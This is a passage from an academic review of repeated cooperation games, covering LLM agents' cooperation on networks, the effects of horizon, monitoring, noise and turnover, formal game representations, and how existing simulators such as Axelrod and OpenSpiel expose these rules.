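In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues put LLM agents on the networks from the 2012 experiment, with the same payoffs. Before each round, each agent saw its neighbours' last moves and earnings. The prompts called the moves "green" and "brown" to make models less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma. Nine open-weight models produced very different levels of cooperation on the grid. The researchers chose Llama 4 for the rest of the study because its cooperation level there was closest to the human average. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates, in percentage points.

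| Network | People: average | Llama 4: average | People: spread | Llama 4: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed links | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Grid, links change every round | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Hubs, fixed links | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Hubs, links change every round | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

As with people, the agents' cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and the two fixed networks gave similar averages. The researchers picked the model for its match to the human average, which weakens this as evidence of human-like behaviour. The averages also don't show that the agents responded differently from people to topology. On the network with hubs, fixed links raised people's cooperation by 8 points and lowered the agents' by 5.

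Individual agents resembled people less. On the grid, they differed from one another far less than human players do. Their spread was closest to the human one on the fixed network with hubs, but even there, players who tossed a weighted coin would have matched the full distribution of human cooperation rates better. The agents also followed different decision rules from people. After defecting on the grid, they responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with players who chose their moves at random, the ups and downs in cooperation on the fixed networks looked more human, but the decision rules still did not match people's.

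*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) compared more kinds of network, using 50 agents built on a small, 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The prompt gave each agent one of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types, and each agent chose a separate move for every neighbour. The agents cooperated most on a regular network with four neighbours each. Cooperation fell as Qiu replaced more of the local links with random long-distance ones, and a network with hubs came in between. Qiu argues that the long-distance links let defectors reach clusters of cooperators that would otherwise have been stable.

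In two-player games, agents with "feeling" personalities cooperated 76% of the time and those with "thinking" personalities 22%. On the network with hubs, overall cooperation ranged from 28% to 67% depending on the personalities of the best-connected agents, who made up at most a tenth of the population. Part of this effect is probably direct, because an agent with many neighbours makes many moves per round. Changing a hub's personality therefore changes a large share of all moves even if no other agent responds.

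## Horizon, observation, noise and changing membership

Lawlor and colleagues' six axes omit how long a game lasts, what players see of each other's moves, how often a move goes wrong, and whether the payoffs and players stay the same. Two games that match on all six axes can differ in any of these, and that difference can determine whether players cooperate.

### A known last round

Suppose two players know that their donation game will last exactly ten rounds. In round 10 both defect, whatever has happened before, because there are no later rounds to affect. In round 9 both defect too, because the partner will defect in round 10 anyway, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, shows that constant defection is the only subgame-perfect outcome. If the game instead has a 10% chance of ending after each round, it still lasts ten rounds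 on average, but the players never know that a round is the last. Cooperation is then an equilibrium, because δ is 0.9, which is above the threshold of 1/3.

Backward induction rules out cooperation only when the stage game has a single equilibrium. Suppose players could also quarrel, which gives the quarreller −2 and the other player −3, or −2 each if both quarrel. Mutual quarrelling is a second equilibrium, worse than mutual defection. In a two-round game, the players can agree to cooperate in the first round, then in the second to defect if both cooperated and to quarrel if not. Cheating gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second, so the plan is an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2.

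People do respond to an uncertain end, but only with practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants in prisoner's dilemmas, most of which ended at random. They then estimated how often players would cooperate in the first round for payoffs that match the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1:

| Experience | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
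|---|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Experiments in the 1970s and 1980s found only a weak effect of repetition, but participants played a single repeated game per treatment, so they had no chance to learn.

Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared games that ended at random with games of known length, keeping the expected length the same, and found significantly more cooperation when the ending was random. The evidence from other games is mixed. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a public goods experiment in which contributions were no higher under a random ending, although contributions fell further between the first and last rounds when players knew the length.

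Players who know which round is last still don't defect from the start. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students play 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds each. With experience, most settled on a threshold strategy, which cooperates until a chosen round, or until someone defects, and then defects for the rest of the game. The best reply to a partner who plans to defect first in round 7 is to defect first in round 6, so thresholds should move earlier, and they slowly did. In the eight-round game with the milder payoffs, the most common round for a first defection (excluding round 1) moved one round earlier for every ten games played, while first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90%.

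These opposite trends explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether people learn to defect sooner. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated 1,000 further games. First-round cooperation could remain above 80% in the eight-round game with milder payoffs, but it soon fell below 10% in their other three treatments.

Embrey and colleagues found about the same rate of first-round cooperation, mostly between 40% and 60%, in eight-round games with harsh payoffs and four-round games with mild ones. They chose the payoffs so that cooperating required the same confidence that the partner was using grim trigger. Many researchers had assumed that long games start more cooperatively because people struggle to reason back through many rounds, but the extra rounds of reasoning made no visible difference here.

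In a ten-round donation game, grim trigger earns more than always defecting if the partner has more than a 1/18 chance of using grim trigger. The threshold is the same in a game with a 10% chance of ending after each round, so the choice between these two strategies at the start is the same in both games. A known end reduces cooperation gradually, as players learn to expect defection in the last rounds.

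### What players observe

Under perfect monitoring, every player sees exactly what the others did. Under imperfect public monitoring, all players see the same noisy signal of past moves. Under imperfect private monitoring, each player receives a separate signal and doesn't know what the others saw.

Suppose two players learn about each round of the donation game only from a public report. The report always reveals a real defection, but after mutual cooperation it wrongly announces a defection 10% of the time. Both players use grim trigger and so defect forever after the first bad report. If V is the total value of cooperating, then V = 2 + 0.9δV, or 2/(1 − 0.9δ). A defector gets 3 and then nothing, so cooperation holds when

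2/(1 − 0.9δ) ≥ 3, that is, when δ ≥ 0.37.

The threshold is still close to 0.33, but the value of cooperating at δ = 0.9 falls from 20 to about 10.5, because a false alarm ends cooperation after ten rounds on average. If the report covers each player's move separately, shows each cooperation as a defection 10% of the time and still always shows a real defection, the threshold is 0.41 and the value is 7.4.

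Milder punishment recovers most of the loss. Suppose the players also see a shared random number and use it to punish only one bad report in 15. At δ = 0.9 this is just enough to deter cheating, and the value of cooperating rises to 18.9. With perfect monitoring, grim trigger's harshness doesn't lower payoffs because nobody ever triggers it, but once reports can be wrong, a good strategy punishes only as harshly as needed to deter cheating.

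Private signals cause a deeper problem. Mailath and Morris (2005), in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, discuss it with the donation game's payoffs of 2, −1, 3 and 0. Suppose each player gets a separate, occasionally wrong signal of the other's move, and both are supposed to use grim trigger. A player who sees a defection in the first round knows that the partner meant to cooperate, so the signal must be wrong. The partner has probably seen cooperation. Punishing would end cooperation because of a mistake, so a patient player ignores the signal. But if both players ignore signals of defection, defection goes unpunished.

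In one solution, from Sekiguchi (1997), each player chooses at random, at the start, between grim trigger and always defecting. A bad signal could then mean that the other player really is defecting, so it makes sense to act on it. This works as long as δ isn't too close to 1. For more patient players, Sekiguchi split the rounds into several interleaved games, much as Ellison did for anonymous strangers.

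Mailath and Morris also studied signals that are private but nearly always agree. They found that strategies which depend only on the last few signals generally remain equilibria. Strategies that can react forever to one early signal, as grim trigger does, generally stop being equilibria once the private signals are detailed enough. A small change in what players observe can therefore rule out strategies that work when everyone sees the same report. Letting players send messages can help, as Awaya and Krishna's example with the coloured lights showed.

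People cooperate more under imperfect monitoring than this theory might suggest. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) ran the same prisoner's dilemma under all three kinds of monitoring, with δ = 0.9 and public and private signals that were wrong 10% of the time. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette's review, first-round cooperation in the last four games was 65% with perfect monitoring, 73% with public signals and 61% with private ones.

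The strategies changed more than the cooperation rates did. The main cooperative strategies punished the first defection under perfect monitoring, but with noisy signals they were lenient, waiting for more than one bad signal before punishing. After punishing, participants with private signals were less willing to return to cooperation than those with public signals.

Less accurate signals can still reduce cooperation. In an experiment by Matsushima and Toyama that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, first-round cooperation was 78% when private signals were right 90% of the time and 44% when they were right 60% of the time. The lower figure is close to what the review's estimates predict for a one-shot game. Patience and accuracy have to be considered together. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a limit on players' incentives that depends on both.

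### Mistakes in execution

A player may also see everything correctly and make the wrong move. Suppose two players use tit-for-tat, and A defects by accident in round 2 (C is cooperate, D is defect):

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C |
| Player B | C | C | D | C | D |

Each player copies the other's last move, so the retaliation goes back and forth until another mistake interrupts it. While it lasts, each averages 1 a round instead of 2. A second mistake may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. If a player who means to cooperate is as likely to make a mistake as one who means to defect, the players spend a quarter of a long game in each of the four possible outcomes and average 1, however rare the mistakes are. When players take turns, tit-for-tat recovers no better, and win-stay, lose-shift no longer returns quickly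 to cooperation.

Players can escape these feuds by sometimes forgiving, but too much forgiveness invites exploitation. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) calculates how forgiving a strategy can safely be when it reacts only to the partner's recent moves. With one round of memory, it can cooperate after a defection with a probability of at most 1 − c/b, which is 2/3 when b = 3 and c = 1. With two rounds, the limit rises to an average of 5/6 after a single remembered defection and stays at 2/3 after two in a row. Longer memory therefore allows a milder response to a single defection, which may have been an accident.

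### Tournaments with noise and random endings

Tournament results also depend on the mistake rate and the length of the matches. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) drew 11,400 random groups from a library of 195 strategies. They entered each group in four kinds of prisoner's dilemma tournament, for a total of 45,600 tournaments. Matches had either a fixed number of rounds or a random ending, with or without noise that flipped some moves. Of the tournaments with noise or random endings, the main analysis used only those where the chance of a flipped move or of the match ending was at most 10% a round. This left 1,150 tournaments with noise, 1,134 with random endings and 117 with both.

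The table gives the places of six strategies, ranked by their median finish. A dash means that a strategy was outside the top 15.

| Strategy | Fixed length | Fixed length, noise | Random ending | Random ending, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved HMM 5 | 1 | 9 | 4 | – |
| DBS | 13 | 1 | – | – |
| Evolved FSM 16 | 2 | 14 | 1 | – |
| Raider | – | – | – | 1 |
| Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
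| BackStabber | 15 | 4 | – | – |

Each of the four kinds of tournament had a different winner, and tit-for-tat didn't make the top 15 in any of them. The two strategies whose names begin with "Evolved" but don't include "Noise" are small programs trained without noise, and both ranked several places lower in tournaments with noise. The version of the 16-state program trained with noise never ranked first but was in the top four in every kind of tournament. DBS, designed for noisy games, won at least half of the noisy fixed-length tournaments it entered.

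BackStabber uses the length of a match to defect in the last two rounds. It did well when the length was fixed but dropped out of the top 15 when the ending was random. Harper and colleagues had excluded strategies like this from their tournament, where players weren't supposed to know the length.

Winners were also more forgiving when there was noise. Without noise, many of them never cooperated in the round after they had cooperated and their partner had defected. With noise, no winners behaved this way.

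Matches with fixed and random endings differed in length as well as in what players knew about the end. Fixed matches lasted 1 to 200 rounds, about 100 on average, while a match with a 5% chance of ending after each round lasts about 20 on average. Some of the difference in rankings may therefore come from shorter matches. Separating the two effects would require random endings with the same average length as the fixed matches, as in Dal Bó's experiment.

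### Payoffs that change

In the games so far, the payoffs have been the same in every round. They can also depend on what the players did earlier, as in games that Christian Hilbe and others studied in 2018. Overfishing, for example, leaves less to catch next year.

Suppose the benefit of a donation is 3 if both players cooperated in the previous round and 1.5 otherwise, while the cost stays at 1. Both players use win-stay, lose-shift. A player who defects gets 3, then 0 in the round of mutual defection, then 0.5 when cooperation resumes at the lower benefit, and 2 from then on. Cooperating would have paid 2 in each of those rounds, so cooperation holds when

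2δ + 1.5δ² ≥ 1, that is, when δ ≥ 0.39.

If the benefit were always 3, the threshold for this strategy would be 0.5, and if it were always 1.5, no discount factor would be high enough. Moving between the two games makes cooperation easier to sustain with this strategy than in either game alone, because a defection also makes the next game worse. Grim trigger's threshold stays at 1/3, since mutual defection gives a payoff of 0 at both benefits.

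Payoffs can also change for reasons outside the players' control. In an experiment by Rojas that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, pairs of sellers knew before each round whether demand would be low, medium or high. Sellers colluded less when demand was high and undercutting a partner was most profitable, and they colluded more once demand fell. In another, by Kloosterman, participants cooperated more in a first prisoner's dilemma when later rounds were likely to have payoffs that favoured cooperation.

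### Players who come and go

Suppose that after each round of the donation game there is a 10% chance that a newcomer who knows nothing of the past replaces a player's partner. Cheating gains 1 and costs 2 in every later round that the same partner stays, so cooperation holds when 0.9δ ≥ 1/3, or δ ≥ 0.37, the same threshold as with the false alarms. But newcomers start by cooperating, so an honest player still gets 20 in total at δ = 0.9, rather than the 10.5 with false alarms. A simulator therefore can't represent replacement by lowering δ to 0.81, which would keep the temptation to cheat the same but reduce the value of cooperating to 10.5.

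Turnover is more damaging when players choose when to leave. A cheat who can always find a new, trusting partner escapes punishment, just like a cheat who can change names, so the community again needs something like dues for newcomers.

In a group, arrivals can also change the game for everyone. For example, in a public goods game with r = 1.5 and δ = 0.6, six players can just sustain full cooperation. Seven would need a δ of about 0.61, so at 0.6 no equilibrium includes any contributions. If the six know when the seventh will arrive, that date acts like a known last round, and cooperation unravels before the seventh joins. Lawlor and colleagues include the number of players in their list, but a single fixed number can't describe this game.

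### When a feature deserves its own axis

A feature deserves its own axis if a designer can change it without changing any other axis and the change affects which outcomes players can sustain or how they actually play. The horizon easily meets both conditions, since a ten-round game and a game with a 10% chance of ending after each round can match in everything else. In theory, the distinction between impatience and a chance that the game ends does not meet the second, because both enter players' calculations as the same δ.

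Misread moves and mistaken moves start the same feud between two tit-for-tat players, but a mistaken move also changes what the players receive in that round. The two also differ in what an honest explanation could correct. In an experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, participants could see both the move a partner intended and the move the computer carried out, and most responded to the intended move. A simulator therefore needs one setting for how often moves go wrong and another for what players learn about those errors.

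Whether a feature passes the second part of the test depends on who is playing. Payoff scale fails in theory but passes for some of the LLM agents that Han and colleagues studied. Any list of axes has to stay open, because a new kind of agent may respond to a feature that earlier players ignored.

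## Formal models that can express every axis

A simulator can vary a rule only if its formal model can represent that rule. Researchers mostly use four kinds of model: payoff tables, game trees, stochastic games and partially observable stochastic games. Each can represent rules that are impossible or awkward to represent in the simpler ones.

### The payoff table

A payoff table, or normal form, lists every player's payoff for every combination of choices. For example, the donation game's table has four cells with two payoffs each. A payoff table shows the number of players and how their payoffs relate, but it doesn't represent turns, observations or messages.

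A table can describe a repeated game if its rows are whole strategies instead of single moves, but it grows very fast with the number of rounds. In a two-round donation game, a strategy specifies a move for the first round and a second-round move for each of the four possible first-round outcomes. That makes five decisions and 2⁵ = 32 strategies. With three rounds there are 21 decisions and more than two million strategies per player.

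### The game tree

The extensive form represents a game as a tree of moves. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which introduces a software library for research on games, defines it with seven components, ⟨N, A, H, Z, u, τ, S⟩. The table applies them to one round of the donation game between Ann and Bob, with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Component | Meaning | Donation game |
|---|---|---|
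| N | The players, plus a special player called chance | Ann and Bob |
| A | The actions | Cooperate, defect |
| H | The histories, meaning every sequence of actions from the start | Seven: the start, two after Ann's move, four after Bob's |
| Z | The histories at which the game is over | The last four |
| u | The payoffs at each ending | (2, 2), (−1, 3), (3, −1), (0, 0) |
| τ | Who moves at each history | Ann at the start, then Bob |
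| S | Groups of histories that the player to move can't tell apart | Bob's two positions form one group |

Game theorists call the groups in S information sets. Bob's two positions share one because he has to choose without knowing what Ann did. Verbal descriptions of games often leave the information sets implicit. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) presents a program that uses an LLM to turn written descriptions into trees. The program identifies the information sets in a separate stage before building the full tree.

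Repeating the game means attaching a copy of the tree to every ending and adding up the payoffs, discounting the later ones. If the players see each other's moves after every round, each has four information sets in the second round, one for each outcome of the first. The tree represents a 10% chance of ending after each round as a chance move. Ten rounds produce 4¹⁰ endings, or about a million.

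Each of the six axes then corresponds to a change in one or more components:

| Axis | Components | Change to the donation game's tree |
|---|---|---|
| Number of players | N | Add Carol, who moves after Bob and has one information set containing all four combinations of their moves |
| Moves | τ, S | Split Bob's information set in two, so that he sees Ann's move |
| Payoff | u | Change the numbers at the endings; with c = 3, each pair adds to zero |
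| Identity | N, S | Begin each round with a chance move that picks Ann's partner, and merge her information sets for different partners if she can't recognise them |
| Communication | A, H, S | Let Ann send one of two messages first, each followed by a copy of the original tree, and give Bob a separate information set for each message |
| Topology | u, S | With more players, make each player's payoff depend only on the neighbours' moves, and let players see only those moves |

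Cheap talk leaves the payoffs u unchanged. Charging for a message lowers the sender's payoff at every ending that follows it. A fully binding promise to cooperate removes "defect" from the sender's later actions. A hidden type, such as a partner who may be a permanent defector, is a chance move at the start that only the partner sees. Mistakes are chance moves placed after a player's choice.

### Moves face down

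The tree puts Ann's move before Bob's, although they move simultaneously in the donation game. Lanctot and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to explain why this is harmless. The first player writes a choice on a piece of paper and puts it face down, the second does the same, and then they turn both papers over. The second player doesn't know the first player's choice when choosing, so both face the same decision as in the simultaneous game.

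The tree still has to put one player first, which makes two players with identical roles look different. For any payoff table, *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation* (Sudhölter, Rosenmüller and Peleg, 2000) constructs a unique tree that preserves all of the table's symmetries.

OpenSpiel also allows nodes at which all players act at once. Lanctot and colleagues note that researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, which studies programs that learn by trial and error alongside each other, have traditionally treated simultaneous games separately. Simultaneous nodes are slightly more general, because a turn-based game becomes a simultaneous one if everyone except the player to move can only pass.

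The practical reason to use simultaneous nodes is that a program can sometimes solve the game backwards, one round at a time. It works out the value of the last round, adds that value to the payoffs in the round before, and continues to the start. A face-down tree splits each round into moves that the program can't solve separately. In matching pennies, for example, the second player's best choice depends on how likely the first player was to choose heads. The method works well in two-player zero-sum games, where every round has a single value, but in other games a round may have several equilibria with different values.

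### Which trees describe the same game

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) calls two games strategically equivalent if each player's strategies in one game correspond one to one with their strategies in the other, and corresponding strategies always give the same payoffs. The normalisation by Marris and colleagues preserves the equilibria of a one-shot game but fails this test because it changes the payoffs.

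An older definition also ignores duplicate strategies, treating two trees as equivalent if they have the same reduced normal form. *Compactification of Extensive Game Structures and Backward Dominance Procedure* (2019) describes how merging duplicate strategies produces this form. For example, a player who defects in round 1 never uses a plan for what to do after cooperating, so strategies that differ only in that plan always lead to the same result. In the three-round donation game, merging cuts each player's strategies from over two million to 128.

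In *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form*, a 1952 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, the mathematician F. B. Thompson gave four transformations that are enough to turn any finite tree into any equivalent one:

| Transformation | What changes | Example in the donation game |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange of moves | Two players who can't see each other's choices swap places | Bob puts his paper down before Ann |
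| Coalescing of moves | Two choices in a row by one player become a single choice | Ann chooses a message and a move together, instead of one after the other |
| Addition of a superfluous move | A player makes an extra choice that affects nothing | Ann picks a colour that nobody sees |
| Inflation or deflation | Positions that differ only by the player's own earlier choice split or merge | In round 2, Ann no longer remembers her own first move |

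Letting Bob see Ann's move isn't on the list. It gives him four strategies instead of two, since he can plan a separate response to each of her moves.

In *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games*, Elmes and Reny (1994) later argued that one of these transformations, inflation-deflation, changes a game's strategic features. It can destroy perfect recall, the property that players remember everything they knew and did. They show that for finite games with perfect recall, the other three transformations, one of them modified, are enough to convert any tree to its reduced normal form.

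Trees with the same reduced normal form can also differ in which threats are credible. Suppose that in the snowdrift game one driver decides first and the other watches. The second driver might plan never to shovel, and the first would then do best to shovel. This is an equilibrium, but it isn't subgame perfect, because a second driver who saw the first sit still would earn 2 by shovelling and 0 by refusing. Now suppose the second driver must give a referee a sealed plan covering both cases before the first driver decides. The payoff table is the same, but the second driver can't reconsider, so subgame perfection no longer rules out the threat. *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games* describes this tension and examines which parts of the tree's structure survive in the reduced normal form.

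Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni (2019), in *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures*, use a stricter test that compares the possible paths of play as well as the payoffs. They prove that two trees pass it exactly when one can be turned into the other by interchanging simultaneous moves (or making them truly simultaneous) and by coalescing or splitting moves. The sealed-plan version of the snowdrift game fails this test.

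Even these two transformations may matter to real players. Battigalli and colleagues point out that when two players choose in secret, one after the other, only the first can worry about being spied on. Coalescing can matter too. If Ann sends Bob a message and makes a hidden move, the order makes no difference in theory, since both versions coalesce into one choice of a message and a move. Yet in Charness's experiment, messages lost most of their effect when senders wrote them after choosing their moves.

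Other experiments compared equivalent forms directly. In *Evidence on the equivalence of the strategic and extensive form*, Cooper and Van Huyck (2003) had people play the same 2×2 games as trees and as tables, and found that their choices differed systematically. In *A Laboratory Investigation of Multiperson Rationality and Presentation Effects*, Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson also found that presentation significantly affected which strategies people chose.

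The way payoffs are displayed can change how people play. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. In equilibrium the first player takes at once. Crosetto and Mantovani (2018), in *Representation effects in the centipede game*, made the payoffs harder to read without changing them, and play moved further from the equilibrium.

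The presentation of a game also affects how LLM agents play it. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) had them play a repeated route-choice game that researchers had earlier run with people. How the prompt recorded earlier rounds, for instance as a summary or as the full chat, significantly affected how close the agents came to equilibrium. A simulator therefore needs to store how it presents a game to the agents as well as the game itself.

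### Trees that no one can play in real time

A tree can also describe a game that its players can't play. *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games* (Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer, 2015) gives an example where a coin toss decides which of two players goes first. Each player in turn guesses whether she went first, and earns 1 if she is right. In the tree, a player's two positions share an information set, so she averages 1/2 whatever she does. But if the organiser asks one player at one o'clock and the other a minute later, and both know the schedule, a player with a watch can always guess correctly.

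Asking both players at the same moment would hide the order, but the organiser can't do this if the second player is asked only when the first has guessed correctly, because the organiser must then wait for the first answer.

A tree is exactly timeable if every move can be assigned a time so that each move comes at least one unit after the move before it and all positions in an information set have the same time. One can test this by merging each information set into a single point and checking whether the arrows between the points form a loop. In the coin game, play can go from the first player's set to the second's or the other way round, so there is a loop and no timing works. The donation game's tree has no loop, so it can be timed, with Ann moving at time 1 and Bob at time 2.

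The organiser can prevent most of the leak by drawing a random slot for the first question and asking the second in the next slot. With 101 slots, there is a 98% chance that neither player learns anything from the clock, and adding more slots makes the leak as small as the organiser likes.

Jakobsen and colleagues prove that every tree can be approximated this way, but some trees require an enormous amount of time. The time needed can grow as a tower of powers with 1/ε at the top, where ε measures how much the timing may reveal. The tower's height is proportional to the number of players. Even a short tower such as 2^(2^(1/ε)) is a 309-digit number at ε = 0.1.

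These results assume that players can sense time. A program can do so only if it can read a clock or track its own computation, so software may be able to play trees that people can't. Jakobsen and colleagues mention a similar case with memory. Testers comparing two poker programs can reduce the role of luck by erasing their memories and replaying the same hands with the roles reversed, which is impossible with people. A simulator for both people and programs should refuse untimeable trees or warn the designer about them.

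### Stochastic games

A game tree grows with every round, even if the rules never change, and an endless game needs an infinite tree. A stochastic game avoids this by representing the current situation as a state. In each round the players act and receive payoffs that depend on the state and their actions, and then the game moves to a new state, possibly at random.

The ordinary repeated donation game needs only one state. The version in which the benefit falls from 3 to 1.5 after any defection needs two, one for each benefit. Sixteen payoffs and a rule for choosing the next state describe this second game for any number of rounds, whereas its tree for ten rounds has about a million endpoints. A game that ends at random needs an additional final state, which the players reach with some probability after each round.

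In a basic stochastic game, everyone sees the current state. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a partially observable stochastic game by adding to this model a probability distribution over what each agent observes. An agent's strategy can then depend only on its own past actions and observations. The designer decides what an observation contains, including whether it shows the other agents' actions.

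### Public and private observations

*Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) defines a factored-observation stochastic game, which splits each player's observations into a private part and a public part. Its eight components are ⟨N, W, p, w⁰, A, T, R, O⟩. N is the set of players, A their actions, W the set of states and w⁰ the initial state. The function p gives the players who act in each state, and there may be one, several or none. T determines the next state, R the payoffs and O the observations.

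In the donation game, p specifies that both players move simultaneously, R pays each player 2, −1, 3 or 0, depending on their moves, and T continues the game with probability 0.9 after each round. O makes both moves public after each round.

Changing O alone switches the game between perfect, imperfect public and imperfect private monitoring. A message is an action that affects O but not R. T determines how often players make mistaken moves, and O separately determines whether players see the intended move, the actual one or both.

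To represent turns, the designer uses one state in which Ann acts and another in which Bob acts. The order is visible if O reports Ann's move before Bob chooses, and hidden otherwise. For networks and private conversations, Kovařík and colleagues describe an extension in which an observation can be public within any subset of players, such as a player's neighbours.

The distinction between public and private observations matters because players can know the same thing without knowing that the others know it. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a traveller landing at an airport, with a friend who would gladly pick them up. Even if both know this, the traveller should probably take a taxi if they haven't discussed it. A public observation, such as a card placed face up, removes the doubt. Public observations also let a program split a large game into parts, because every player can ignore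 situations that the public information rules out.

The classical tree discards this information because it defines information sets only for the player about to move, so it doesn't record what the other players know at that moment. Kovařík and colleagues show that different games can therefore share the same classical tree. When they tried to work out the public information in one hand of poker from the tree alone, the best existing method found five public stages where a reader would expect twelve.

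They also prove that any factored-observation game unrolls into a timeable tree with perfect recall, and that every such tree comes from some factored-observation game. The unrolling makes simultaneous players choose one at a time, without seeing each other's choices, and then uses a chance move to produce the next state and observations. So for games that real people could play, the model can express everything a classical tree can.

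These models describe a game's rules, not how players learn or change their strategies, so they leave out the order in which neighbours on a grid copy each other's strategies. Lanctot and colleagues similarly leave it to the learning agents to discount payoffs.

### The size of the payoff table

All four models need payoffs, and a full list of them quickly becomes too long to store. With n players and two actions each, there are 2ⁿ combinations of moves and n payoffs for each, or n × 2ⁿ numbers. Two common restrictions make the list much shorter:

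| Players | Any payoffs | Payoffs depend only on counts | Payoffs depend only on four neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | – |
| 10 | 10,240 | 200 | 320 |
| 30 | About 32 billion | 1,800 | 960 |

The third column covers anonymous games, in which a player's payoff depends on its own action and how many others choose each action, but not on which others choose them. With ten players, between 0 and 9 others can cooperate, so each player needs ten payoffs for cooperating and ten for defecting. That makes 20 per player and 200 in total. *An Efficient PTAS for Two-Strategy Anonymous Games* (2008) studies two-action games of this kind. The list of payoffs is also shorter when there are more actions. In an example from *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games* (2025) with five agents and three actions, each agent's list shrinks from 243 payoffs to 45.

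The last column describes graphical games, in which players are linked in a network (Kearns, Littman and Singh, 2013, *Graphical Models for Game Theory*). Each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of their neighbours. If every player has two actions and four neighbours, each player's payoff table has 2⁵ = 32 entries, however large the network is. Any game fits this format if every player is linked to every other, but the format then saves no space.

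A sparse network doesn't by itself make equilibria easy to find. Kearns and colleagues give an efficient method for finding approximate equilibria when the network is a tree, which has no loops. Rings and grids are also sparse, but they have loops, so this method doesn't cover them.

Many games satisfy both restrictions. On a grid where only the number of cooperating neighbours matters, each player needs only ten payoffs, five for cooperating and five for defecting. *Computing Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games* (2012) describes action-graph games, which can exploit both restrictions by linking actions instead of players. In one example, ice cream vendors choose among four locations, and each vendor's payoff depends on how many vendors choose each relevant location, not on who they are. Action-graph games can also represent any graphical game as compactly as its own graphical representation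 does.

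## How existing simulators represent the axes

A program can use a formal model that expresses every axis and still let users change only a few rules by editing a value. To change the others, an experimenter has to write code.

Existing simulators represent the axes in different ways. Gambit stores finite games as trees or payoff tables and calculates their equilibria. The Axelrod library, a Python package, runs prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Lanctot and colleagues introduced the OpenSpiel library. PettingZoo gives learning programs a common interface to multi-agent games. FAIRGAME runs repeated games between LLM agents, and Huynh and colleagues extended it to three players.

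In the table, "setting" means a user can change a value, "new code" means somebody has to program the rule, and "fixed" means the program's design rules out the change. Gambit users don't have to program, but most changes require a new game tree.

| Axis | Gambit | Axelrod | OpenSpiel | PettingZoo | FAIRGAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of players | New tree | Fixed at two per match | Setting in some games | New code | New code |
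| Moves | New tree | Fixed as simultaneous | Setting if the order stays hidden, otherwise new code | New code | New code |
| Payoff | Setting | Setting | Setting for payoff tables | New code | Setting |
| Identity | New tree | New code | New code | New code | Setting for what the prompt tells an agent about its opponent |
| Communication | New tree | Fixed as none | New code | New code | Unused in Huynh and colleagues' games |
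| Topology | New tree | Setting | New code | New code | New code |

Payoffs are the easiest rule to change, and none of the five programs offers all six axes as settings. PettingZoo's column is uniform because PettingZoo standardises only how agents connect to a game. Each game's developer writes the rules and may make some of them settings.

Gambit can represent any finite game, but it solves games and doesn't run agents in them. Lawlor and colleagues noted in 2018 that it also requires the payoffs in advance.

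### Many settings for one game

The Axelrod library covers a narrow range of games in depth. It has more than 230 strategies, and a user can set the four payoffs directly or supply a separate payoff table for each player. In an example tournament from Axelrod's *Use different stage games*, one player always cooperates, one always defects and one plays tit-for-tat. With the default prisoner's dilemma, the defector comes first and the cooperator last. When mutual defection gives each player −10 and the other payoffs are 0, −1 and 1, the cooperator comes first.

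In Axelrod, users set the topology with a list of player pairs, and two players have a match only if the list links them (*Create spatial tournaments*). Every linked pair plays its own match, so a player can punish one neighbour and keep cooperating with another. The list alone can't represent a ring on which each player makes a single move that applies to both neighbours. Qiu's NetworkGames program also takes the network as an input.

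The Axelrod library lets a user set the match length that players expect separately from the real length. In an example from *Set Player information*, one strategy defects in the last two rounds. In a five-round match it defects in rounds 4 and 5. If the user tells the players that the same match will last six rounds, it defects only in round 5. A user can also tell players that the match is endless and then stop it after five rounds.

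### Arena's division of labour

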